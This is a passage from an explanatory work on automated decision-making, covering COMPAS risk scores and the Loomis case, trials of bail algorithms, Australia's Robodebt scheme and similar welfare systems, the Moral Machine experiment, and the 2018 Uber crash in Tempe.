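The argument for comparing error rates is that mistakes harm people. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone who scores above a threshold. If that policy added one year, black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would serve, on average, about 78 days more than white defendants who would not reoffend, even though the score is calibrated. Longer criminal records do not fully account for the gap. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness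 of the charge, the odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones.

How much this matters depends on what a high score leads to, as with the bank's fraud detector. If a high score puts someone in jail, the false positive rate measures how many people who would not have reoffended are jailed anyway. A court ought to know that rate for each group, because calibration alone is too weak a standard for decisions about jail.

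### Arrests and crimes

So far "reoffend" has meant "get arrested again", but arrest is only a proxy for crime. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people in the "no new arrest" rows probably committed a new crime.

This matters more for fairness when police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 40% and 25%. A program that learns from those records will rate the first group as riskier, and it will still pass a calibration test because the test uses the same records.

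Drug offences come close to this example. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which black people make up about 12.5% of Americans who use illegal drugs but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest black people for possessing it at about twice the rate of white people.

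Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that fairness need not make society worse off. They built a model from the COMPAS data and adjusted it so that it rated black and other defendants high-risk at similar rates. The number of black defendants it wrongly rated high-risk fell from 63 to 2, but the number it rated low-risk who then reoffended, according to the records, rose from 107 to 250. They argue that this rise is not a true loss of accuracy, because the records are biased.

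That goes further than their evidence. They say there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, so they cannot know how many of those 250 people did serious harm. The bias also seems to vary by offence. In a 2021 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Allen Beck compared arrests with victims' descriptions of their attackers and found no significant racial difference between the two for the most serious non-fatal violent crimes. This suggests that arrest is a much worse proxy for drug crime than for robbery, and that a score that counts both as "reoffending" is hard to defend.

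Their argument is stronger when they cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that there are almost always several models with about the same accuracy, some of which treat groups more equally than others. A developer who has not looked for a fairer model can't claim that accuracy requires unfairness. Courts could also predict something they record directly, such as missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates because the data depend less on where police patrol.

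### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk in all three categories, and the judge cited them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated his right to due process because the formula was secret, so he could not challenge its validity, and because it took his sex into account (ABA Journal, *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*). Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

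All seven justices ruled against Loomis. Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that Loomis could at least check the answers used to calculate his score. The court also accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate. The Florida data support this. Among people with high scores, 61% of men reoffended but only 48% of women, so a score that ignores sex can exaggerate the risk that women will reoffend.

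The justices did limit the use of scores, which may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also receive written warnings with a score that the formula is secret, that no study had confirmed that it worked in Wisconsin, and that research suggested it might rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record how they had used a score. She also complained that the court had not understood COMPAS well enough, because the lawyers could not answer the justices' questions about how the program worked. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

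The maker of COMPAS, equivant, welcomed the ruling. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* emphasises that the score was not decisive, since the judge had other reasons for the sentence. This defence is awkward because a court has no reason to buy a score that never changes a decision.

Checking the answers is also a weak safeguard if the weight given to each one is unknown. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers but could not show the board how much it had affected the score. Rudin and colleagues suspected that such errors were common. Under the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling in Europe, a company that cites trade secrecy must at least let a court or regulator see the material.

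### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached a result. Its owner may keep it secret, for commercial reasons or to stop people from gaming it. The people affected may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the program may combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that even an expert with full access cannot make sense of how it reached the result.

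Loomis's main problem was secrecy. If COMPAS is roughly a weighted sum, its maker could print it on a page or two, and an expert witness could explain it to a judge. Publishing every weight of a large neural network would not make it understandable in this way.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a rival score that dozens of American jurisdictions use before trial, shows that courts do not need a secret formula. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and its scoring rules are public, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a client's score by hand. But trials of the PSA have since shown that publishing a score's rules does not make it accurate.

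### Formulas and human judgment

Judges also have to predict reoffending, and psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgment long before COMPAS. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly beat the formulas in only 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience made little difference to the results, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

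One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while people give weight to a defendant's manner or to the last case they heard. Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we know he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. However, people think they have found such exceptions far more often than the exceptions actually occur.

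The best evidence about judges comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases were assigned more or less randomly to judges, some stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and let an algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. They can then compare how the remaining 80 behaved with how the strict judge's 80 did.

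In simulations, the algorithm did much better than the judges. It could cut crime, which here meant mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh on low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

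If these figures are even partly right, refusing to use a formula also harms people. Some are held in jail although they would have returned to court, and others are harmed by someone a judge should not have released. Weizenbaum held that some judgments belong to people whatever the results. That view is much harder to defend for bail than for punishment, because a judge deciding bail is mainly making a forecast.

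But the gains were simulated using an algorithm built for the purpose, on the assumption that courts would follow it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions improved results. Whether replacing all the judges' decisions would also improve results depended on how undesirable one considered jailing people.

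### The test against lay people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people with no training. They recruited about 400 people online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The descriptions included each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. The participants' pooled predictions were 67% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

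Equivant replied that most of the 137 questions concern defendants' needs, such as treatment or housing, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. This answers the charge that the company needed 137 questions to match a model that used two inputs, but it also shows how little the public had known about the formula.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) raised a more serious objection, that Dressel and Farid had told participants after each prediction whether it was right, while judges never get feedback so quickly. Dressel and Farid had also shown participants only a few relevant facts, while judges must pick out the relevant facts from police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's appearance. When Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback, people predicted less accurately than the formulas, and extra information about each defendant helped the formulas more than it helped people.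 Dressel and Farid's result is therefore weak evidence about judges. Their two-input formula is a stronger argument against COMPAS, because it suggests that courts could get the same accuracy from a rule that anyone can check.

### What the scores change in court

Even a good prediction helps only if judges use it well. Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of how such predictions affect decisions. From 2017 to 2019, the commissioners who set bail saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without payment when they saw the PSA and 58% when they did not.

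Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offence in the cases with the PSA and 27% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the trial and found that the PSA's advice did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have committed a crime, and following a large language model would also have made them worse.

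This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the New York study, because the two studies tested different kinds of algorithm. The New York algorithm learned from a large body of local cases, while the PSA adds up a few facts using the same weights everywhere. In Dane County, people with high PSA scores misbehaved only slightly more often than people with low ones.

In another trial, in Utah, judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail against its advice to release in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. When the PSA favoured release, judges without it demanded money about 80% of the time, and judges with it about 72%. The score made judges more lenient, though they still usually rejected its advice to release. In Imai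 and colleagues' analysis, whether that was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks it is to demand bail unnecessarily.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign in this research that these judges shared the automation bias of the radiologists and students who followed a computer's wrong suggestions. They concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on decisions before trial and at sentencing. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores for some sentencing decisions, the scores' influence faded over time. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the judges there were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and that the expected gain in public safety did not appear. The judges had a reason to be lenient, since many of us think youth makes people less to blame, but a risk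 score only reflects that it makes them more likely to reoffend.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large American city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' departures were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

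*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the two groups differed. The better judges considered relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts, including race, and released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Exceptional facts like Meehl's broken leg do therefore occur in these cases, but only a minority of judges can recognise them.

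Judges also have their own reputations to consider. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation to be lenient, apart from the information in the score, made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. This is probably because following the recommendation gives a judge some protection if the defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed.

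A more basic problem is that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, not whether bail would help. Some defendants would behave well either way, some would offend either way, and bail might make others behave worse, perhaps because they lost their jobs. Imai and colleagues therefore propose scores that estimate the effect of each possible decision. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues estimated that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect forecast of risk could not have improved the results much. Some cheaper measures work without any prediction. In a 2020 study of New Yorkers with summonses for minor offences, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth.

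## Robodebt and automated welfare debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to raise debts against welfare recipients, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. American judges can ignore the risk scores they are shown, and often do, but the Australian government planned for most Robodebt cases to go through without review by an official. The scheme made unlawful demands on about 433,000 people, using simple arithmetic to calculate the debts.

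### How averaging created a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, which recipients report to Centrelink, at the time part of the Department of Human Services. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get the full benefit for it, even if she was well paid the month before. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a 2017 Senate inquiry report, explains that employers, by contrast, had to give the tax office only a yearly figure for each worker, without stating which weeks the person had worked.

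The department had yearly income figures but wanted fortnightly ones, so its software spread each total evenly over the period of employment on file, often the whole year of 26 fortnights. It then compared these fortnightly averages with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

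| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |

Although she owes nothing, the software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times, for a total of A$5,850. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435.

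A more sophisticated program could not have got the right answer from the same figure. If she had secretly earned A$2,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and nothing for the rest of the year, the tax office would have held the same total of A$26,000. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady wages, and people often claim benefits because they have lost a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for a later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. The tax year begins in July, so a student who lives on benefits until November and then starts a full-time job earns most of that year's wages in its second half.

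### What the staff used to do

The former judge Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its overview, which a legal blog reprinted as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department checked for overpayments before Robodebt. The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, and each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Officers sometimes averaged a recipient's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

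In 2009–10, according to the Senate inquiry, these checks showed that about 25.5% of the discrepancies involved correct payments. In 2015 the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. At the same rate, about 221,000 of those would have involved correct payments. The share was probably higher, because officers had always started with the most suspicious files. As with the bank's fraud detector, widening the search to less suspicious cases produces more false alarms for each real case.

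From September 2016 the department sent out as many as 20,000 notices a week, a number that had once been a year's work. Each notice listed a yearly income figure, which the recipient had to confirm or correct online. If recipients did not reply or could not document their earnings, the software used the average. It could also use the average if they confirmed the yearly figure because it was correct, and nothing on the screen warned them of this. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

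The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, since only about 40% had made contact in its 2015 pilots. It was writing to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date. It asked for records up to five years old, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

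Malisa Golightly, a senior official, told the Senate inquiry that the department had always gone to the individual first, and that it now wanted to spare everybody the trouble of approaching employers. Asking recipients first is sensible, because they know when they worked, but the department then treated their silence as proof of a debt. Normally a creditor has to prove that someone owes money. The scheme also left recipients, such as a former waitress whose café had closed, to find their own pay records, although only the department had the legal power to compel employers to hand them over.

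Recipients could not check the calculation either, because the debt notices did not explain it. Eric Loomis also faced a secret formula, the one behind his COMPAS score, but Robodebt's formula could have been explained in a single sentence.

### The size of the debts

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court approved the first settlement of a class action by recipients. The judgment put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion. The government had recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, in some cases by taking their tax refunds or using debt collectors. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower.

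The court declared a debt invalid if the government had relied on averaging alone, without evidence that the person's income was steady. Some people with invalid debts had still been overpaid. Nobody knows how many, because finding out would have required the checks that the department had dropped.

Many people told the court about their anxiety, hardship and shame at being treated as cheats. One mother said her son killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she believed he did not owe. A later judge in the same case referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

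The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme instead cost A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

### Who knew what

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation, but this warning no longer appeared by 3 March. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the government assessed income would not change.

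By January 2017, newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the Royal Commission later thought the government should have stopped or drastically revised the scheme at that point. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for the earlier legal advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. His April 2017 report found that the system's debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

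People could also appeal to a tribunal, and by the end of May 2017 its members had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. European law relies heavily on the right to human review. Here the reviewers were independent, well informed and correct, but their decisions helped only the few people who appealed, because the department did not have to change its software when it lost. The department also never appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone.

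In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version. In September 2019, with a second court challenge pending, the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, finally stated that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The minister ended the practice that November.

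### Findings against individuals and a second settlement

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. He approved a settlement of A$112 million, in addition to the government's promised refund of the money it had collected. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the welfare recipients' lawyers had never seen.

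The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the anti-corruption body's reasoning that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and a second inquiry was unlikely to find much. Former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025.

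The National Anti-Corruption Commission released its results in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four had not acted corruptly. The commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and there was not enough other evidence to prove an offence.

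The Royal Commission had found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) replied that the new report cleared him of that allegation and of corruption.

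In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the agreement in June 2026 and called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". With legal and administrative costs, the total could reach A$548.5 million. People who lost money to an averaged debt can either take A$1,750 without providing evidence or claim for their individual losses, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Most of them will also have had a refund. If a debt contributed to someone's death, people close to that person can claim for their own resulting illness.

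About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, far fewer than the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. One recipient objected that many others would not realise they had to register, since the 2021 settlement had not required it. The objection has some force because Robodebt itself had depended on people answering letters.

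### Whether the algorithm was to blame

Robodebt fits the term "AI" only loosely, because its software did not learn from data or make predictions. Definitions vary. *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), an academic book, counts automated decision-making as part of AI, while the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions are older than AI and include systems that simply calculate a payment by formula. The label matters for lawmakers because a law that covered only programs that learn would not have applied to Robodebt.

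Robodebt was also mainly a failure of policy. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that relied on the same tax data when people did not respond. The software had faults too. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing these faults would not have prevented the bill sent to the woman in the example.

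Automation let the department apply a bad rule hundreds of thousands of times before the objections reached anyone who had to listen. Reviewing 20,000 files a week in the old way would have taken about 50 times as many staff, and the promised savings depended on not hiring them. Officers who telephoned people before raising debts would soon have heard about seasonal jobs and closed cafés.

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compared the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blamed the people who had misjudged what the machine could do. This is fairer than blaming the algorithm, but it makes the affair sound like an honest mistake, even though lawyers had told the government what was wrong with the calculation before the scheme began. The name "Robodebt" is also a little misleading, because it draws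 attention to a robot and away from the people who dropped a legal warning from a Cabinet paper.

Blaming two corrupt officials would also leave out the people who left the law firm's opinion in draft, chose not to appeal the tribunal's decisions, or did not ask an obvious question. But Robodebt left no real responsibility gap, because recipients could hold the institution itself to account. Beach thought it might have been hard to prove what individual officials had in mind, but "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for what they did. The parties settled, so no court tested this view.

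### The Netherlands and Michigan

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a program that learned from data. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on correct and incorrect past applications to score the risk that a childcare benefit claim contained errors. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found that they received no explanation for the scores. The model also used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, a practice the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020.

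The model helped officials choose whom to check. Under a harsh rule, a parent who could not show that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs could then have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also found many families without the model, through fraud investigations of childcare agencies. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Unlike in Robodebt, staff looked at individual files, but they still applied the rule.

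Michigan's unemployment agency made an error much closer to the Australian one. Its MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, spread employers' quarterly pay figures evenly over the weeks of the quarter and treated mismatches with people's weekly claims as signs of fraud. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped using, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment.

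The state later reviewed these fraud findings. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. Still, staff involvement was a poor safeguard, since 44% of the fraud findings in those cases were wrong.

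### Benefits decisions in 2025 and 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with rules that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit them. More than three years later, Australia has neither. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public in January 2025 but has not said when it will publish a draft. In September 2026 an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review. It was still before the lower house in November, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

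The same article describes a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, on a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs. In one way this is stranger than Robodebt, because assessors meet the older people and have the relevant knowledge, but are not allowed to correct the tool's result. The report calls for compulsory audits and a public list of such systems.

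A second Australian system went wrong because nobody updated it when the law changed. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of job seekers who had not met their obligations. The software went on cancelling them automatically, affecting 964 people by July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the problem in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework: when the law is changed but the system isn't*.

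Other governments use predictive models to choose which claims to check. Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair one for welfare applications, as MIT Technology Review and its partners reported in June 2025. The city adjusted the training data because an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. In a live trial, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

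In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but an official makes the decision. The department's own analysis, released in 2024, found significant disparities in whom the model selected by age, disability and nationality.

An older British model, which flags housing benefit claims for review, has the clearest published error rates. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it rated high-risk involved a wrong payment. In normal use the figure was 37% in 2020–21, 34% the next year and 37% the year after, according to official figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and *The Guardian* reported in 2024. Roughly two thirds of the flags were therefore false alarms, and they affected more than 200,000 people. These figures don't include wrong payments that the model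 failed to flag. People whose claims were flagged had to produce documents for their local council, which is a nuisance and can be frightening, but the council checked the documents before it changed anyone's benefit.

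## Driverless cars and the question of whom to save

A car at 40 miles an hour travels almost 60 feet every second, so nobody can review its software's decisions before they take effect, whereas a council has time to check a benefit claim. In the 2000s some philosophers and computer scientists concluded that such machines would have to make moral decisions without human help. As driverless cars came closer, much of the public debate was about whom a car should save if it could not save everyone. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman whom its software had never classified as a pedestrian.

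### Machine ethics

Supporters of this idea called it machine ethics. James Moor, who proposed the four levels of ethical agency, argued in 2006 that more powerful machines would need more powerful ethics. In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen wanted machines to respond to the morally relevant facts of a situation, and they did not think this required consciousness. They described two main ways to build such a machine.

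One way to decide whom a driverless car should save is to write down principles in advance and have the program apply them. Principles can conflict, however. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two people, the law forbids both outcomes. A rule to minimise deaths would settle more cases, but only if the program could predict who would die. Even a simple rule such as "protect pedestrians" requires a program that can recognise a pedestrian.

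The other way is to have the program learn from people's judgments. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried this on a small problem in medicine. A patient refuses treatment, and a care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program inferred a rule from four cases that ethicists had answered. The worker should try again if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The rule also matched the ethicists' answers in the other 14 possible cases.

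That is a good result, but people had already done the hardest part by choosing the duties and scoring the options. Delphi, a 2021 program, had no preset duties or scores and was trained on about 1.7 million human judgments. Many of its answers were sensible, but it also told a user to commit genocide if that would make everybody happy. Programs that learn from people can also copy their prejudices, as the admissions program at St George's did.

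### Forty million choices

In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a game called the Moral Machine online to find out what people wanted driverless cars to do. Each scenario showed a car whose brakes had failed. In one, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Players clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of 13 scenarios.

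The scenarios varied nine things, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so players saved the younger group about three times out of four. Players had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

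Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their players' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Players in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for high-status characters.

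### Objections to the game

Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 that real drivers hardly ever face such a choice, and that a car could not reliably detect one. A car with enough time to compare two groups of people usually has enough time to brake. Awad and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection, arguing that nobody knows how often these dilemmas occur, since drivers who die cannot report them, and that people should agree on an answer however rare they are. This is a reason to have a policy, but not to give it priority over better brakes and sensors.

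Their better reply was that cars constantly divide smaller risks between people. A car overtaking a cyclist with a lorry in the next lane has to choose how much room to leave on each side, since moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The game included no choices like this. In its scenarios, each option determined with certainty who would live and who would die, and the car always classified everyone correctly.

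A different objection is that a majority can be wrong. In 2017 a German government commission proposed that cars should never choose between victims by age or other personal features, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues did not think the commission had to follow public opinion, but they argued that governments should know what the public thinks because people may refuse to accept cars whose rules they find repugnant. They warned of a backlash if a car sacrificed children.

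The Moral Machine game may not have measured what the public thinks. Its players chose to take part and, as the researchers acknowledged, were not representative of their countries' populations. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out in 2020 that the game also forced players to choose between, for example, saving a man and saving a woman. When Bigman and Gray let people say that a car should treat the two equally, most did. People may also approve of one kind of car but buy another. In a 2016 study by three of the game's creators, most people thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers.

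### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system was approaching at about 45 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the system and take over in an emergency, sat in the driver's seat.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed this timeline of the software's actions in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

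| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
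| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to consider pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

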